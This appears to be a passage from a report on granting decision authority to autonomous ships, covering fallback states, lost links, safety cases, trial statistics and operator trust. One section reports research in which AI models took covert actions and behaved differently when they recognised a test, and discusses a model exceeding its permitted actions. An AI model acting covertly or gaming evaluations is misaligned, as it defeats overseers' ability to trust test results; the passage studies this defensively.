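Finally, the grant states when the authority lapses. It could end on arrival, when the master withdraws it, or after 12 hours without contact. It should also stop when engineers change the software, and resume only after someone has checked the grant again. Under the Code, owners should re-evaluate how the ship operates after such changes, and da Luz wants trials to include software updates that alter the division of tasks. But a ship at sea must keep some authority. When the 12 hours run out, it should still be allowed to avoid collisions, reach a waiting area and stay there.

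### From the first warning to an override

The Code uses a second term, the operational envelope, for the capabilities and limitations of the ship as a whole, because one failed function doesn't necessarily put the ship outside its limits. If one function leaves its operational design domain but the ship can still operate within its envelope, the ship is in a degraded state. If the ship leaves its envelope, it should enter a fallback state.

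Suppose the example ship enters fog while one of its two radars is out of order. Its cameras are designed for visibility of at least 2 miles.

1. Visibility falls from 5 miles to 3 in 20 minutes. At that rate it will reach 2 miles in another 10 minutes, so the ship alerts the operator now.
2. Visibility drops below 2 miles. The cameras are outside their design conditions, but the remaining radar still works. The ship slows down and continues in a degraded state.
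3. The remaining radar fails. The ship can no longer detect other vessels reliably, so it enters a fallback state at once. It tells the operator why, what it is doing and how long it can continue.
4. The operator acknowledges the alert, studies the situation and either leaves the ship in its fallback state or takes control.
5. If the operator takes control, the ship ignores its own navigation software and confirms the change on the operator's screen.
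6. When a radar works again, the ship checks that it is back within its limits. A person then agrees to return it to normal operation.

The early alert in step 1 gives the operator 10 minutes before the cameras become unreliable. The slowest captain in Wróbel and colleagues' survey needed that long to understand an emergency. If the first alert had come with the radar failure, the operator would only then have begun to assess the situation. The Code calls for an alert both when a critical system is about to exceed its design conditions and when it has done so. It also calls for one if the ship cannot enter a fallback state, in which case a separate contingency plan applies.

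Christensen and colleagues designed their harbour experiment around a short version of this sequence. A study for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) examined the same transitions from the operator's side. It described the boundaries at which a ship's functions pass from normal to abnormal operation and then to a lower-risk state, and combined them with the tasks the operator would have to perform.

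The rule on overrides changed between the draft and the final Code. The 2024 draft, as quoted by Christensen and colleagues, called for people to be able to override the navigation system "at all times". The adopted text requires this from any location where someone can control navigation. Nobody ashore can do so when the link is lost, so the adopted wording is easier for an unmanned ship to meet. Elsewhere in the Code, however, the master is still expected to have the means to intervene when necessary.

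An operator who successfully takes control can also steer the wrong way. In 2015 a car carrier and a ferry collided in the River Humber after a pilot became disoriented, partly because the bridge's design restricted his view. Palbar Misas, Tam and Jones, in *Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience*, warn that remote operators could misjudge a vessel's motion in the same way. A camera pointing to one side could cause this, so the screen should show the ship's heading and actual direction of travel before the operator touches the controls.

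### Changing the voyage plan without an answer

The 2024 draft barred navigation software from using or changing a voyage plan without approval from the person in charge. The adopted Code keeps this rule, and the master's approval should include checking that the plan is correct. Software that can write its own plan should present it in a form the master can approve.

Taken literally, the Code doesn't allow a ship that loses its link a day before it reaches a storm to choose a new route around it. Under the Code, the software should alert the master if conditions require a departure from the plan, but without the link the alert won't arrive.

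Allowing for deviation in the voyage plan is part of the answer. The Code lets the ship follow its route within "predefined limits of allowable deviation", and refers to IMO's *Guidelines for Voyage Planning* (2000) for the factors to consider. Two miles on either side is ample for passing a ferry but of little use for avoiding a storm. An owner could make the corridor 200 miles wide, but the master's approval would then place very little limit on where the ship goes.

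A better solution is for the master to approve alternatives before departure. The software then chooses between routes the master has already checked. Voyage plans for crewed ships commonly include such alternatives, for example an emergency anchorage. The Code doesn't state whether switching to an approved alternative counts as changing the plan, so the owner should ask the flag state to accept the arrangement in writing.

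Fallback states and contingency plans give the ship further options because the flag state reviews them with the rest of the ship's design. A ship that leaves its envelope can carry out the response set for that case even if the voyage plan doesn't mention it.

These measures don't cover an event that nobody foresaw. If the storm blocks both alternative routes, the software may be able to calculate a safe third route, but under the Code it should not use that route without the master. The ship would have to slow down or go to a waiting area, even if that were more dangerous. A flag state could permit the third route, since the Code isn't mandatory. This would be easier to justify if the permission limited new routes to deep water and required the ship to return to the approved plan when contact resumed.

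### Choosing a fallback

Stopping is the simplest response, and it makes sense in open water with no other ships nearby, especially if the ship can no longer detect what is ahead. In a traffic lane, however, a stopped ship is an obstacle, and another ship two miles behind it at 15 knots would reach it in eight minutes. A ship with its engines stopped also drifts, as the Navy's boats did off California in August 2025. At 1.5 knots, it would drift 36 nautical miles in a day.

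A vessel with suitable thrusters can hold station, using power to stay where it is, which suits a survey vessel waiting for a short outage to end. Melon Robotics, an unsigned online guide and so a weak source, recommends that a vehicle that loses contact near an installation hold position or surface. It warns that the battery and the current may limit how long the vehicle can wait. A vessel holding station beside an oil platform could drift into it once the battery runs out, so it should move away while it still has enough power.

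If a ship loses its remote link, continuing on its last instructions suits a narrow channel, where it has no room to turn or stop, but can be dangerous on the approach to a harbour. If the port closes its entrance an hour after the link fails, the ship may continue towards a blocked channel because its instructions are out of date.

Returning to port is attractive because the owner gets the vessel back and the route is familiar. It is probably the best option for a survey vessel a few miles from a sheltered harbour, with reliable positioning and calm weather. But the route back may be more dangerous than the vessel's current position. CHIRP's *Unmanned survey vessel (USV) capsizes*, from a confidential incident-reporting programme, describes a vessel whose managers extended its mission under commercial pressure, although the marine team was worried about the weather. The extension took the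 vessel beyond its planned limits, and it capsized in a busy stretch of water on the way home and was later recovered. Software that turned back as soon as conditions approached the limit might have prevented the accident, but only if the managers couldn't overrule it. A grant of authority should therefore state who ashore may extend a mission.

Going to a safe waiting area, such as a sheltered anchorage a few miles off the route, often combines the advantages of leaving traffic and staying in place. The Code calls for anchors that the ship or a remote operator can release during a fallback state. However, an anchor can damage a cable on the seabed, and a waiting area can fill up. If a satellite network fails and 20 ships from the same fleet head for the same anchorage, they will create heavy traffic when nobody ashore can supervise them. The owner could prevent this by assigning each ship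 its own place to wait.

The right choice can change within minutes, so the Code's form has space for several fallback states and the order in which the ship should try them. In a traffic lane, the example ship could continue at reduced speed to the next exit and then go to its waiting area. If its engines failed on the way, it would anchor where the depth and seabed allowed, or drift and warn other ships by radio.

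### An example for a cargo ship

The table uses invented limits for the 90-metre container ship as an illustration. A real owner would have to test them and agree them with the flag state. On a good link, the operator receives live video and the ship receives commands within a second. On a degraded link, short messages and single pictures get through, but video doesn't. The ship treats the link as lost after one minute without a usable exchange.

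| Decision | Good link | Degraded link | Lost link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Ship decides within 2 miles of its route, or further away in immediate danger. Operator can override. | Ship decides within the same limits, at no more than 10 knots. Operator can send a new course or speed, but doesn't steer by hand. | Ship decides within the same limits, at no more than 8 knots. |
| Weather diversion | Master decides. Ship suggests routes. | Master decides. If no answer comes within 30 minutes, ship slows to 6 knots while it waits. | Ship may take one of two approved storm routes, but only when it reaches the last safe place to turn. |
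| Port of refuge | Master chooses the port and arranges entry. | Master chooses. Ship waits outside until the master confirms entry. | Ship may go to the waiting area off the nearest approved port after a fire, flooding or serious engine fault. It may not enter. |
| Rescue | Master decides how to help. Ship slows down, keeps the people in view and sends an alert without asking. | Master decides from still pictures. Until an answer comes, ship stands by 300 metres away. | Ship decides to stand by 300 metres away and calls for help by radio. It may not go closer or leave until others take over. |
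| Abandoning the voyage | Master decides. | Master decides and confirms the order with a second message. | Ship may not abandon the voyage. After 12 hours it goes to an approved waiting area and stays there. |

As the link gets worse, the ship gains the authority to choose a storm route, but it must sail more slowly and may not enter a port or abandon the voyage.

The 300-metre limit in a rescue is the hardest to defend. It protects people in the water from a ship that may misjudge their position, but they could drown within sight of the ship if no one else comes. If a ship had recovered people safely in trials without a crew, its owner could allow it to go closer.

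Several rows can also apply at once. Suppose the link fails at 02:00, and at 05:00 the ship finds a drifting boat and stands by. At 09:00 the waves exceed 4 metres, putting the ship outside its operational envelope. Under the rescue row it stays beside the boat, but under the weather row it may have to leave. At 14:00 it would have to go to a waiting area under the 12-hour limit. The order of priorities in the grant has to determine which row prevails. Because lives come first, the ship should stay as long as it can control its own movement without endangering the boat. Engineers would have to build that exception into its fallback states too, or the ship might leave as soon as the waves passed the limit.

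### When control goes wrong

#### Nobody knows who has control

In the Singapore Strait, the crew of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* believed they had lost steering, then mishandled the controls while transferring them. The ship veered off course and collided with the tanker *Alnic MC*, and some of the sailors died. Palbar Misas and colleagues describe the case as an automation surprise, in which a system acts in a way its users don't expect. The crew were all on board, but an operator ashore who gets no response from the rudder also has to consider that the link may have failed.

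Early signs of this problem include commands that have no effect, two stations sending orders at once, or records of a period when neither the operator nor the software was steering. The Code calls for transfers without loss of control, so the old controller should keep control until the new one has accepted it. If the old controller disappears, the software takes over after a fixed time.

Sending more confirmations can't guarantee that the ship and the operator have the same record of who is in control. When the ship confirms a transfer, its message may not arrive. The operator can acknowledge it, but that reply may also be lost, and so on. One record of who is in control therefore has to be decisive, and the best place for it is aboard the ship, next to the rudder and engines. If the operator's screen hasn't received that record for ten seconds, it should show "control unknown" instead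 of the last status it received.

#### Control flips back and forth

Suppose a weak link works for 48 seconds of every minute, then fails for 12. If the software takes over after 10 seconds without contact and returns control after 10 seconds with it, control will change hands 120 times an hour. The software may cancel a turn that the operator has begun, then return control halfway through the correction. The records will show many short periods of control, often with contradictory commands.

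The remedy is to make the software wait before it returns control. If it waits for five minutes of unbroken contact, it will take over once and keep control until the link improves. This delay should apply only to automatic returns. An operator who sees an immediate danger should still be able to override the software during any of the 48-second periods. If contact fails again, the software should finish the operator's manoeuvre or end it safely.

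#### An old command arrives

An operator might order a 30-degree turn to the right to avoid a ferry, only for the network to delay the message by four minutes. At 12 knots, the ship would travel 0.8 nautical miles in that time. The ferry would be gone, and a fishing boat might be in the way. A digital signature would let the ship verify that the operator sent the command, but not whether the turn still made sense.

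Each command should have an expiry time so that the ship does not act on it too late. A rudder command might last two seconds, a change of course 30 seconds and a new destination several hours. This normally requires accurate clocks at both ends. Alternatively, each command can include the number of the latest status report the operator had seen. The ship then checks by its own clock how long ago it sent that report, and rejects the command if the report is too old. It should tell the operator about the rejection, since someone who believes the ship is turning may not send the order again. Records of when each command was sent and carried out would reveal delays before they caused an accident.

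#### The ship doesn't notice that it has left its limits

A ship can check the height of the waves, but it may have no measurement that shows its cameras are missing small boats. If salt covers the lenses, the software detects fewer vessels, and the ship may appear to be in light traffic, well within its limit of eight ships. Christensen and colleagues point out that engineers also can't easily list all the conditions in which AI that learns from examples works well, because those conditions depend on its training data.

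The clearest sign that the vessel has missed a problem is that an operator has to take control without having received an alert. Other signs are a radar that shows ships the cameras don't, or an empty sea where traffic is usually heavy. The software should compare independent sensors, and if they disagree without explanation, it should slow the vessel and alert the operator. It should also treat missing data as a breach of its limits. These checks won't help if every sensor fails to detect the same boat, so coastguards and other ships need a way to contact the operator when they see the vessel behaving strangely.

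## Testing whether the onboard system deserves authority

Before accepting a grant of authority to the ship's software, the flag state needs good reasons to believe the software will decide well. In many industries, developers present such reasons in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A regulator or other reviewer then decides whether the argument is convincing.

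### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case for the container ship might include the claim that, if the ship loses its link and finds a drifting boat in waves of up to 4 metres, it will stand by 300 metres away and call for help at least 95% of the time. The argument for this claim has four steps. The cameras must detect the boat, the software must recognise that people need help, the ship must stop at the right distance, and the radio call must go out. Each step needs its own evidence, such as test results.

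If each of the four steps works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole response works only 81% of the time. To reach 95% overall, each step has to work about 98.7% of the time.

The case for giving the onboard system authority applies only up to its wave limit. Tests in 4-metre waves don't show what the ship will do in 6-metre waves, and tests with one make of camera may not apply to another.

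A ship has so many parts that a single argument about all of them would be too long to follow. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) describes a way to argue about each part separately and join the results with contracts, which state what each part will do as long as certain conditions hold. For example, a contract might guarantee that a tracking program will list every boat longer than 5 metres within a mile, provided that visibility is at least 2 miles. If the owner replaces the cameras, engineers have to check that guarantee again, but they may not have to repeat every test of the collision-avoidance program that relies on it.

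*Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design* (Glomsrud, 2024) applies contract-based design to collision avoidance on a ferry and discusses how simulation can check whether a part meets its contract. Contracts might have helped with the Navy's boats off California, where onboard systems and software from different companies failed to communicate.

Critics object that safety cases can create false confidence because they are very difficult to write adequately or review properly. The developer also wants approval, so it may look mainly for evidence that supports its safety claim. A reviewer can counter this by asking, before the tests begin, which results would make the developer withdraw the claim.

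### Listing what can go wrong

Approval under the MASS Code has five steps, which may overlap: a preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. The ship should be as safe as people would expect a conventional ship to be. Before testing, the company should assess the risks and submit a plan for checking the ship's functions. According to the text in IMO's report, the plan should cover faults, fallback states, and unexpected inputs, including their order and timing. Timing is worth checking because it caused the trouble on both Deep Space 1 and New Horizons.

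Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, compared 15 methods of finding and assessing hazards. Seven of them can cover both technical faults and human mistakes, though some need extensions to do so. One of the seven is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. Applied to the drifting boat, it might go like this:

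1. Name the loss to prevent. People in the boat die because nobody helps them.
2. Map who controls what. The camera software informs the operator, who commands the ship.
3. Look for commands that would be dangerous if someone gave them, left them out or sent them too late. The operator might fail to order the ship to stop.
4. Work out how this could happen. The software may have labelled the boat as a buoy, or the operator's screen may have shown an old picture without a clear warning.

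In the last case, the screen works as its designers intended, but the design is inadequate. Neurohr and colleagues put such hazards in their own category, alongside those from data communication, the screens and controls, and the operator.

They propose a shared database of hazards in these four categories. A company that wanted an operator to take over its ship at a harbour entrance could start from the hazards others had found in the same situation, then add any new ones. This would save work each time someone sought certification for a new ship and centre. The database is still only a concept. The comparison of methods was a preliminary judgement by experts, who considered which categories each method covers but not how well.

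A shared list could also pass its omissions on to every company, for example if it left out fire, as the captains in Wróbel and colleagues' survey did at first. Hazard analysis gives engineers a list of things to test, but it can't prove that the list is complete, and it often gives only a rough idea of how likely each hazard is.

### Simulated encounters

Engineers can test dangerous encounters in a simulator without putting anyone at risk. Many use the 22 Imazu scenarios, a standard set of encounters with a high risk of collision. *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* (2026) describes ways to judge the results, including the closest distance between the ships and errors in speed and heading. Its simulator adds weather that interferes with the sensors and shallow water that limits where the ship can go.

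A fixed set of 22 scenarios makes it easy to compare two programs. But developers know the scenarios in advance and can adjust a program until it passes them all, so a perfect score is weak evidence of how the program will handle any other encounter.

A computer can also search for encounters that end badly. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) sets up such a search with one ship under test and two others. The ship's simplified collision-avoidance program has a known weakness: it deals with threats in order of priority and can't take all the other ships into account at once. In the earlier example of three ships meeting at one point, a program like this might turn away from ship A and into the path of ship B. The search ought to find encounters that expose this weakness, so the program is a useful test of the search method.

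A simulated collision is good evidence of a fault if the same encounter could happen at sea. The number of collisions found doesn't show how often they would happen at sea, because the search is designed to find the worst cases. If it finds none, the program may be sound, or the search may have missed the dangerous encounters.

Simulation also can't reveal failures caused by something missing from the simulator. If salt on the camera lenses caused half of all serious failures at sea, and the simulator didn't include salt, a million failure-free hours in the simulator would provide no evidence about that half. Engineers can look for such gaps by repeating real encounters in the simulator. If the real ship passed another at 600 metres and the simulated one passes at 900, they should find out why before trusting the simulator's other results. The Code recommends model tests or simulation before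 a full-scale test of the ship, but simulation should not replace that test.

### Trials with people aboard

The flag state may issue a provisional certificate once the individual systems have passed their tests and it has accepted any simulation results. The certificate lets the ship begin operating for a set period in a set area while testing continues. The Code calls for extra protection during these tests, and the most obvious form is a crew who can take control.

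At first, the crew can steer while the software only records what it would have done. This is safe, and officers can review the differences afterwards. But if the software would have turned when the officer didn't, nobody can tell how another ship would have responded to the turn, so the software eventually has to steer, with an officer ready to stop it.

The crew can also stage events that may not occur by chance during the trial. They can cut the link, switch off a radar or set a boat adrift with dummies in it. These tests show how the real cameras, engines and rudder perform together in real waves. They are weaker evidence of how an empty ship would perform, because a crew helps in ways that may go unrecorded, such as wiping a lens or restarting a pump. The trial log should therefore include all such help.

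In June 2026, the Korean technology company Avikus announced a study of a "conditional unmanned bridge", where the crew would remain aboard but nobody would stand watch during quiet ocean passages. According to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*, the test case is an ore carrier that can load about 325,000 tonnes. Polaris Shipping will use data from the ship's voyages to decide when the bridge may be empty, taking into account how quickly the crew can respond. The classification society ABS will assess the concept's safety. Its chief technology officer expects the main difficulty to be how the software, the ship and the conditions interact.

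The announcement gave no results. Avikus, which sells navigation software, expects the unmanned bridge to be the first kind of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the MASS Code. It would be easier to justify than an empty ship, because the crew could make repairs and take over. But response times could be long, since the slowest captain in Wróbel and colleagues' survey needed half an hour for a routine call. Light traffic also makes the study a poor guide to busy waters.

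### Supervised operation

When the crew leaves, an operator ashore supervises the ship. This stage tests the ship, the link and the control centre together, including whether the operator can intervene remotely. The Code calls for remote operators to take part in testing under realistic conditions before the ship and centre receive their certificates.

Operator interventions make the software harder to judge. An operator who takes control two minutes before a possible collision may prevent an accident, but nobody then learns whether the software would have turned in time. The software looks better than it is if the company ignores the intervention, but counting every intervention as a failure makes the software look worse when operators are cautious, and they may come under pressure to wait longer before stepping in.

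One solution is to replay the encounter many times in a simulator, starting just before the operator took over and varying what the other ship does. If the software avoids a collision in 90 of 100 replays, the company can count the intervention as a tenth of a failure. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the simulator, but it uses information that would be lost if the company counted only accidents.

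### How many clean hours are enough

Suppose serious failures happen at random, at an average rate of r per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore

r = 3 / n

To show that serious failures happen less than once per 100,000 hours, a company needs 300,000 hours without a serious failure, or 34 years for one ship sailing without a break. If the true rate were higher than once per 100,000 hours, a ship would have had less than a 5% chance of going that long without one.

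| Clean record | Hours | Serious failures could still be as frequent as |
|---|---|---|
| One ship for a month | 730 | One in 243 hours |
| One ship for a year | 8,760 | One in 2,920 hours |
| Ten ships for a year | 87,600 | One in 29,200 hours |
| Ten ships for 3.4 years | 300,000 | One in 100,000 hours |

Defiant sailed 2,100 nautical miles in roughly 230 hours in September 2025. Even if it had no serious failures in that time, its record would still be compatible with an average of one about every three days. A single failure raises the time a company needs to support the same claim to about 474,000 hours, or 54 ship-years.

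The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, but each software update can change it. If ten ships receive new software every month, they sail a combined total of only 7,300 hours with each version. A month without failures then shows only that the current version fails less than once in about 2,400 hours. Hours sailed with earlier versions can still count for parts that the update didn't affect, and engineers can run recorded encounters through both versions and compare the results. The Code calls for an additional survey after updates that may affect the software's compatibility, security or stability.

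The count is also weaker evidence for waters where the ship has spent little time. If only 3,000 of the 300,000 clean hours were in busy straits, the record shows only that the ship fails there less than once per 1,000 hours, so an owner who wants to send it through straits every day has a much weaker case than the total suggests.

Rare decisions are the hardest to test by counting hours. If a ship meets people in distress once every two years, a trial of 34 ship-years will include about 17 such encounters. Even if the ship handles all 17 correctly, it could still fail in about one rescue in six. The trial would therefore have to include staged rescues. The company could claim a failure rate below 5% after 59 successes in a row, and below 1% after 299.

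A company can also pass such a test by trying often enough. A program that fails 5% of rescues has about a 5% chance of completing 59 rescues without a failure. If the company tests ten equally poor versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The flag state should therefore agree with the company beforehand on the number of tests and what counts as a failure, and should see the results of every attempt.

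### The risk of losing a vehicle under ice

Autosub3's team could not wait for hundreds of thousands of hours of experience, and could not reasonably lose vehicles to collect statistics, but they had a record of faults and incidents that had not destroyed the vehicle. In *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010) asked eight experts to review 63 of these and judge the probability that each such event would lead to the loss of the vehicle.

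The researchers then used these judgements to estimate the probability that the vehicle would survive to a given distance. They based the estimate on the Kaplan-Meier method, which suits missions because it handles records of different lengths. An actual loss would reduce the estimated survival by a fraction 1/n, where n is the number of missions that had reached that distance. A fault that the experts think would cause a loss 40% of the time counts as 0.4 of a loss.

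Suppose 20 missions reached 10 kilometres, and one had a fault there with a judged 40% chance of causing a loss. The estimated chance of surviving beyond 10 kilometres is 1 − 0.4 / 20 = 0.98. Only eight missions reached 40 kilometres, where one had a fault with a judged 10% chance of causing a loss. The estimated chance of surviving beyond 40 kilometres is then 0.98 × (1 − 0.1 / 8) = 0.968, so the risk of loss on a run of that length is 3.2%.

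The owner can compare this with the risk it is willing to take. If it accepts a 10% chance of losing the vehicle over six equally risky runs, each run may have a risk of at most 1.7%. This run as planned exceeds that limit, so the owner should refuse it. But if the vehicle covers its first 25 kilometres in open water, where a ship can recover it, the fault at 10 kilometres no longer threatens the vehicle. The remaining risk is 1.25%, so the owner can accept the run.

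These numbers are invented, but Brito and colleagues applied their model to missions planned for Autosub3 under the Pine Island Glacier in 2009. Griffiths, in *Results of Expert Judgments*, reports that the campaign's risk estimate was an important factor in managing the vehicle's operations there.

The method depends heavily on opinion. Griffiths warns that experts often have no statistical analysis of earlier failures to guide them. A type of fault that has never occurred adds nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it would be, and the figures for the longest distances may be based on only a few missions. Still, the method makes the experts' assumptions visible, so others can challenge the 40% assigned to a particular fault and see how much the estimate changes.

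A shipping company could ask experienced mariners to judge its own faults and near misses in the same way, but it would have to set a stricter limit on risk because other people could be hurt.

### Extending authority step by step

A company can delegate some decisions before it has proved all of them safe. The container ship's onboard system might first recommend storm routes to the master. If its recommendations prove sound, it could choose between two approved routes when the link fails, at first only in summer and later in winter too. After a failure, the company should return the system to its previous level of authority until engineers have found the cause.

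Governments will also learn from these early ships during the Code's experience-building phase. Da Luz wants the phase to examine near misses and failed interventions as well as count voyages without casualties. He argues that these incidents may reveal more, because they show where a master's authority stops working in practice. His suggested tests include poor connections, simultaneous alerts from several ships, and attempts to override the software under time pressure.

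In *IMO's Autonomous Ship Code Experience-Building Phase (EBP)*, written for the trade body Shipping Australia, Shahbakhsh similarly wants governments to collect evidence of near misses and failed transfers of control. Each report would also record the waters, the mode of operation, where the master was and who had control. Shahbakhsh worries most that companies will submit results from promotional trials in highly controlled conditions, which could give governments false confidence.

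Counting near misses makes statistical sense. Suppose the ships in the trial phase sail for 30,000 hours with no collisions and 30 near misses. The collision record shows only that collisions happen less than once per 10,000 hours. The near-miss rate can be estimated much more narrowly, at between one per 700 hours and one per 1,500. If one near miss in 100 becomes a collision, the best estimate is one collision per 100,000 hours.

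That ratio is a weak point because it may differ between crewed and unmanned ships. An unmanned ship might often pass a little too close to others without hitting anything. Its software might also fail to detect wooden boats, so its records would show no near misses with them. Governments should therefore compare the ships' records with coastal radar and reports from other vessels. They also need to know how often operators tried to intervene, since two failed overrides in 20 attempts are far more worrying than two in 2,000.

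Companies have little reason to report events that make their ships look unsafe. If near misses had a fixed definition, such as any pass within a certain distance, ships could record them automatically, and an honest company wouldn't look worse than one that ignored them.

### When the onboard judge is a large trained model

Engineers can't read the priorities of large trained models the way they can read the penalties in a conventional collision-avoidance program. The safety case for such models, which include the vision-language models that Christensen and colleagues tried in a Norwegian harbour, therefore has to rest mostly on how they behave in tests.

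Tests measure error only in the cases that engineers try, so they can miss a difference between the objective a model learned and the one engineers intended. Suppose engineers train a model on rescues in which help always arrived within an hour. The model may have learned to stay with a drifting boat until help comes, or to stay for about an hour. Both rules would produce the same behaviour in every test with a quick rescue. If help took nine hours, a model following the second rule would leave the boat too early, and more tests would reveal this only if they included a long wait.

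The Code calls for software whose decisions people can explain. Da Luz thinks an explanation need not reconstruct every step of the computation if it lets the master judge whether the result is reliable. In the harbour experiment, a good description did not guarantee a good choice, so engineers would have to test whether a model's explanations help people notice bad choices.

Some general AI models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, September 2025). In tests of OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that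 this awareness made covert actions less common. Part of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

The experiment didn't test ship systems, so it doesn't show that any vessel's software can recognise a trial. But a staged rescue offers plenty of clues that it is a trial, such as a dummy in the water, a support boat nearby and unusually calm weather. A model could respond to those clues just because they were present in its training, without any intention to deceive. Engineers can make the clues less useful by including recordings from ordinary voyages and running some trials unannounced. They should also compare how the ship behaves in trials and in service.

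Tests should also measure how often a model goes beyond its list of permitted actions, because even a small failure rate would matter. A model that oversteps its limits in one decision out of 1,000 and makes 50 decisions a day will overstep them about once every 20 days.

A separate conventional program can check the model's instructions and block any that the model's grant of authority doesn't allow, such as entering a port or going within 300 metres of people in the water. Because this program has only a few fixed rules, engineers can test it much more thoroughly than the model. But it can't correct a bad choice among permitted actions. If the model mistakes a drifting boat for a buoy and continues along the approved route, the program won't block the instruction.

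## Keeping operators' trust in line with performance

When the software labels a drifting boat as a buoy, an operator ashore can correct the mistake by doubting the label and checking the picture. But an operator who doubted everything would also overrule the software when it was right, so the owner needs operators to trust the system about as much as its performance justifies.

Operators may distrust a system that has passed every test, or trust one that has failed several. Wischnewski and colleagues (2023) distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness from the trustworthiness its users perceive, and call trust calibrated when the two match.

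### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a machine will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as letting a ship carry out its own manoeuvre. Trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't determine it. For example, an operator with three alerts on the screen may have no time to check a proposal and accept it without trusting it.

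People who trust a system more than its performance justifies tend to over-rely on it and accept proposals they should have checked. For example, the crew of the *Royal Majesty* let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. People who trust a system too little under-rely on it, like the paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call over-reliance misuse and under-reliance disuse.

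Calibrated trust has to vary with the function and the conditions, because a ship's software may hold a route very well but often miss swimmers, and its cameras may work well until fog comes in. An operator might accept routine course changes in clear weather with little checking, but look at the camera image whenever the software reports a buoy where people could be in the water.

Hiring naturally suspicious operators may not help. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a test of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for the others. This may be because trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

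People can base their trust on how a system has performed, how it works, or what its designers built it to do. Trust that depends on only one of these is more fragile. For example, an operator who knew only a ship's collision record would have no reason to watch it more closely near a boat in distress, even if its software gave no weight to rescuing strangers.

### Asking people and watching what they do

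The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people how far they agree with statements such as "the system is reliable". Asking repeatedly shows how trust changes. In *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025), 26 people with varying maritime experience watched a simulated autonomous ship meet another vessel coming from its right. Their trust grew during routine sailing, fell sharply when the ship chose and carried out its manoeuvre, and then partly recovered. Trust was lower when the ship acted very early or at the last moment.

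The observers weren't necessarily wrong to lose trust so sharply, since routine sailing had given them little evidence about how the ship would avoid a collision. Their distrust of early action is more worrying. An early turn usually leaves more time to correct an error, so an operator who overrode it could make the encounter more dangerous. But the participants only watched, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have taken control.

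People's reported trust can also differ from their behaviour. Palbar Misas, Hopcraft and Tam, in *Future of Maritime Autonomy* (2022), studied 60 navigation students, 82.5% of whom reported only slight trust in the systems they used to navigate. In a bridge simulator, the researchers then moved the ship's displayed position another 300 metres away from its true position every two minutes. The radar picture no longer matched the coastline on the chart, but the students took an average of 8 minutes to notice, by which time the ship was 1.2 kilometres off course. Some groups didn't know which other instruments could confirm their position, so the delay reflects inexperience as well as misplaced trust.

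A company can measure reliance more directly by recording whether operators accept, check or override each proposal, and then working out whether the proposal was right. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes how researchers use signal detection theory for this. The theory counts correct detections and false alarms separately, so an operator can't score well just by overriding everything.

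### When an override does more harm than good

Suppose a ship's software makes 1,000 proposals and 20 are wrong. The operator catches half of the wrong ones but also overrides 3% of the 980 good ones.

| | Operator accepts | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 10 | 10 |
| Good proposals | about 951 | about 29 |

Without the operator, there would have been 20 errors. With the operator, 10 of those remain and about 29 new ones appear, for a total of 39. This assumes that every override replaces a wrong proposal with a good one or a good proposal with a worse one.

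To judge whether operators' trust is well calibrated, the company has to check whether the proposals they override are wrong, as well as how many they override. This operator accepts 96% of the proposals, which is close to the 98% that are right. But someone who overrode 20 of 1,000 proposals at random would accept exactly 98% and catch, on average, fewer than one of the 20 wrong ones.

Oversight can still be worthwhile because some errors do far more harm than others. Suppose 2 of the 20 wrong proposals would cause a collision, and a collision does as much harm as 500 ordinary errors. Suppose also that a wrong override does as much harm as one ordinary error, such as an unnecessary detour.

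| Wrong proposals the operator catches | Total harm, in ordinary errors |
|---|---|
| None, because there is no operator | 1,018 |
| Both collisions and 8 ordinary errors | 39 |
| One collision and 9 ordinary errors | 538 |
| 10 ordinary errors and neither collision | 1,037 |

An operator who catches both collisions prevents almost all the harm, despite nearly doubling the number of errors. An operator who catches only ordinary errors does slightly more harm than good. A wrong override can also cause a collision, and one such collision would cancel half the benefit of catching both.

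The operator in this example catches 10 errors and adds 29 through wrong overrides, so oversight reduces harm only if the average error caught is more than about 2.9 times as harmful as a wrong override. If engineers improve the software until only 2 proposals in 1,000 are wrong, an operator with the same habits will catch one error and add 30, and the error caught would have to be more than about 30 times as harmful. As the software improves, operators should therefore override routine proposals less readily and save their attention for decisions where a mistake could kill someone.

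### What explanations do for operators

An operator needs to know something about how the software reached a proposal to tell whether it is good or bad. Designers have suggested showing the reasons for a manoeuvre, the alternatives, the software's confidence and the collision rule it is applying. Zhang and colleagues reviewed research on such displays and other work on how people interact with autonomous ships. They searched four databases for publications from 2015 to March 2025, found 213 records and kept 100 after removing duplicates and irrelevant work.

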